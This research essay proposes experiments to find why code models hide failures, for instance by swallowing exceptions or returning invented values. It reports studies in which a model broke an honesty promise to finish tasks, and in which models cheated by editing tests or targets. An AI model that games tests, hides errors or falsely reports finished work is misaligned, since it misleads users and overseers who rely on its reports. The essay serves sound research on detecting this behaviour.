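The main reason to test models with unfinished code instead of requests is that base models follow instructions poorly. In *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, syntax errors made up 85% to 87% of the failures of StarCoder2 models, which had no instruction tuning. Syntax errors are visible, so a comparison based on requests could make an incompetent base model look honest. Giving the base model different tools from the post-trained model doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before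 Post-Training* (2026) used different tools on SWE-bench Verified, and therefore presents its comparison as descriptive, not as an estimate of the effect of post-training.

Unfinished code can instead put the post-trained model at a disadvantage. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) sampled 50 failures from each model on tasks that required filling a gap in a program. Redundant code accounted for 10% of the base Qwen2.5-Coder's failures and 48% of the instruction-tuned version's. A model that adds unnecessary code may also add unnecessary error handlers.

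The researchers could reduce both problems by comparing the probabilities of a few possible next words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) did this with yes/no questions, giving base and post-trained models the same prompt format. Every base model put at least 99% of its probability on "yes" or "no", so its answers were easy to read. The equivalent here would be to compare the probabilities of `pass`, `return` and `raise` after `except KeyError:`. This is cruder than reading the whole answer, because `return` could introduce either an invented price or an explicit marker for a missing one. The study should therefore report both measures.

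### A version with a commercial model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the program that scores its work, will reward. The researchers, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints that outsiders cannot get, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that rewarded capability and included no safety training.

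Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred code that catches exceptions and returns a fallback, while users preferred code that stops with an error. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote the kind of code it had learned the grader preferred, the checkpoint was following the grader's preference over the users'.

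Across 14 sets of coding tasks, this tendency grew during the run. The result combines error handling with two style choices, quotation marks and loops, so it doesn't show how much error handling alone changed. A model can also learn a habit from rewards without beliefs about a grader, so a negative result would not have ruled out rewards as the cause.

Their honesty test is closer to the case where a model falsely reports that it finished a task. The model had promised to be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that reward training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects to be rewarded for, at least without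 safety training.

### Comparing a base model with its training corpus

If checkpoints showed that the base model already hid errors, researchers would next test whether it was simply copying people. They would collect error handlers from a public training corpus and from similar files that the model had never seen. They would cut each file after the `except` line, let the base model continue it, and classify the model's version and the programmer's by the same rules.

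The researchers should sample in proportion to the model's probabilities, because a low temperature would exaggerate how often the model writes stock phrases such as `pass`. They should also weight each file by how often the model saw it during training, since model developers often repeat sources they consider good. The unseen files control for memorisation.

If the base model discarded errors about as often as the programmers did, imitation would be enough to explain its behavior. A clearly higher rate on the same files would need another cause, such as the way the model generates text. If the base model matched the programmers but the finished model discarded errors more often, the excess would have to come from post-training.

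Showing that two rates match takes more data than showing that they differ. Kery and colleagues found that 12.4% of handlers in Java were empty. If the true rate were the same, a sample of about 1,040 independent handlers would give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. A corpus with millions of handlers could easily supply that many.

Even if a model discards errors at the same rate as programmers, the programmers may do so mostly where it is safe and the model in riskier places. The study should therefore compare the number of handlers where the programmer raised an error and the model discarded it with the number where the reverse happened. No published study appears to have made this comparison, although it needs no new training or help from an AI company.

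### Asking reward models to score matched programs

The approval version of the rewards explanation rests on the untested assumption that reward models give a higher score to a program that hides an error than to one that raises it. Scoring pairs of programs that differ only in that respect would test this directly. For example, the function above could end by hiding the error or by raising it.

```python
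        return 0.0                      # hides the missing price
        raise ValueError("no price")    # reports it
```

The comments are for the reader, and the reward model would not see them. It would score each pair under two requests. One asks for the price as a number, which makes the error the better choice. The other asks for 0 if there is no price, which makes the fallback correct. The experiment would measure the difference between the two scores under each request. If the reward model scored `return 0.0` higher under both, it would be favouring the fallback whatever the user wanted, as Parris assumes.

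To control for length, the program that hides the error should be the longer one in half the pairs. *CodeScaler* (2026), which trains a reward model for code, examined 347 cases in which the highest-scoring program failed when run. These programs were 28% longer than the correct ones that ranked highest.

Other superficial features also matter. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) is the closest existing study, though it tested language models acting as judges. It changed the appearance of programs without changing what they did, and GPT-4o's accuracy at judging correctness fell by up to 26.7 percentage points. A study of error handling would instead change what the program does when something fails and keep its appearance as constant as possible.

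Human raters should score the same pairs too, some after only reading the code and others after running it on a row without a price. If they preferred the fallback only when they hadn't run that case, better rating instructions might be enough to fix the problem.

### Training copies of one model with different rewards

If a reward model prefers code that hides failures, that would show there is pressure to hide them, but not that the pressure changes how a model writes code. To test whether it does, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, including some impossible ones, and vary only the reward.

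| Copy | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Weak tests | Running to the end and producing output in the right format |
| Strong tests | Correct output, including on damaged or incomplete data |
| Strong tests with credit for stopping | The same, or stopping for a reason that a script can confirm |
| Control | A random score |

The control is needed because further training can change a model regardless of the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* similarly uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do.

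After training, the researchers would give all the copies new tasks and count swallowed exceptions, invented values, false reports, honest stops, and needless stops on solvable tasks. The decisive comparison is between the copies trained on weak and strong tests. If the weak-test copy hid many more failures than both the strong-test copy and the control, the rewards would be a cause. The copy that gets credit for stopping tests the remedy rather than the cause, because a large enough reward could suppress the hiding of failures whatever caused it.

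The reward experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Khursheed and colleagues did part of this, but neither counted swallowed exceptions. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of rewards from that of earlier training. Its models had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The answer went into one file and the test into another, and a model could edit both. It earned the reward if the test passed, so it could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target or the test.

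When they trained eight models with this reward, only two learned to cheat. They then added a step before the reward training, in which models imitated 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that had passed the test, including the roughly 1.2%, fewer than 200, that had passed by cheating. After this step, the models still almost never cheated. But once training with the reward began, most of the models that had not learned to cheat before now did, and Qwen2.5 7B eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat.

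To check that the bad examples caused the cheating, Khalifa and colleagues used sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. In all three small models they tested, cheating began latest with the 5% set. In two of them, it also levelled off at a lower rate with that set.

This is strong evidence, within one artificial game, that stages of training can interact. For most of the models, neither the weak reward alone nor the bad examples alone produced cheating. If hidden failures arise in the same way, there is no single answer to whether the data or the rewards are to blame. An experiment would need at least four copies of the model, one for each combination of clean or contaminated examples and weak or strong tests.

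The form of a failure might also indicate its source. Qwen2.5 7B, whose training included o4-mini's cheats, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5 3B, which was trained on the reward alone, changed the target. The models also differ in size, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it would be easy to check by training copies of one model in each way.

### Varying context and length separately

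Long programs often depend on more files, so ordinary coding tasks can't separate the effects of length and missing context. A factorial design varies each one while holding the other constant. The refund function from the online shop would make a suitable task if the shop's schema were changed to show that orders don't record refunds, making the total impossible to calculate.

Half the runs would include the schema, and the other half an irrelevant file of the same length. Within each half, the refund function would be either the whole task or the last part of a 600-line reporting program. The researchers would classify only how the model handles refunds, because a longer program gives it more places to hide a failure. The figures below are invented to show the pattern each explanation predicts in the share of runs with a hidden failure.

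| Explanation | Short, schema | Short, no schema | Long, schema | Long, no schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Token-by-token generation | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Training rewards | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first column is the most informative. There the model has the schema and only a few lines to write, so it has the information it needs and room to change course. If it still returns 0 for the refunds, the cause must be what it learned. A high rate only in the last column would mean that length and missing context cause the problem in combination.

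The irrelevant file is an important control. In *Learning to Code with Context*, a model stopped inventing code after someone told it to retrieve the relevant file. The file may have helped, but so may the hint that something was wrong. The schema should contain only facts. If it included careful error handling, the model might copy that style, and the training-data explanation would also predict an improvement.

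### How many tasks an experiment needs

Suppose one version of a model hides failures on 10% of tasks and another on 20%. The number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two rates and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 10% and 20%, n is about 199 tasks per version, and for 10% and 15% it is about 686. Testing whether two factors interact takes roughly four times as many tasks as testing one factor, if the effects are equally large.

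These have to be independent tasks, because repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. In Fetanat's study of judge-based scoring, the worst tenth of the 421 prompts accounted for 92.6% of the base model's invalid answers. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten answers to each of 20 prompts provide only about as much information as 36 independent answers (200/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

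Giving both versions the same tasks makes the experiment more efficient, because only the tasks on which they differ count. If one version alone hides the failure on 12% of tasks and the other alone on 2%, about 108 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) analysed programs for construction safety in this way. Claude included error handling far more often than GPT-4o-mini (odds ratio 61), while Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly. However, the presence of error handling is the wrong measure for hidden failures, because `except: pass` counts as error handling but hides errors.

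### Disagreement about legitimate fallbacks

Researchers also must agree on which fallbacks hide a failure. Parris treats a fallback that conceals an error as a fault, though he accepts that some are intentional. Højmark and colleagues treat the choice between returning a fallback and stopping with an error as a matter of style with no correct answer. Both views are reasonable, because whether 0 is an acceptable fallback for a price depends on what the user wants.

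Clear definitions help researchers classify failures consistently. In Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet study, two researchers agreed poorly when they first classified what had gone wrong, but after revising their definitions they disagreed on only 7 of 293 attempts. They used the same process to classify how people rephrased their requests and agreed only 57% of the time, so some judgements remain difficult even with written rules.

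The best solution is to specify in the request how the program should handle problems such as missing values. If half the requests call for counting a missing value as zero and half call for stopping the program, raters don't have to guess what the user wanted. This makes the tasks less realistic, because real users rarely give such instructions. A study could add a third group of requests without them and report those results separately.

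### Tests that need company data

Anyone who can pay for access to a commercial model can vary its context and the length of its output. Outside researchers can run the other four experiments on open models, although training several copies of a large model is expensive.

The results would apply to commercial models only by analogy. Researchers would need OpenAI's checkpoints to find out when GPT-5 began to replace missing columns with row numbers, and its reward model to find out whether human approval encouraged this. For the corpus comparison, they would need the company's training data, or at least a count of the error handlers in it. Højmark and colleagues' work on o3 shows that a company can give an outside group this kind of access without releasing the checkpoints. The same arrangement would allow a test on a few hundred unfinished programs like `read_price`.
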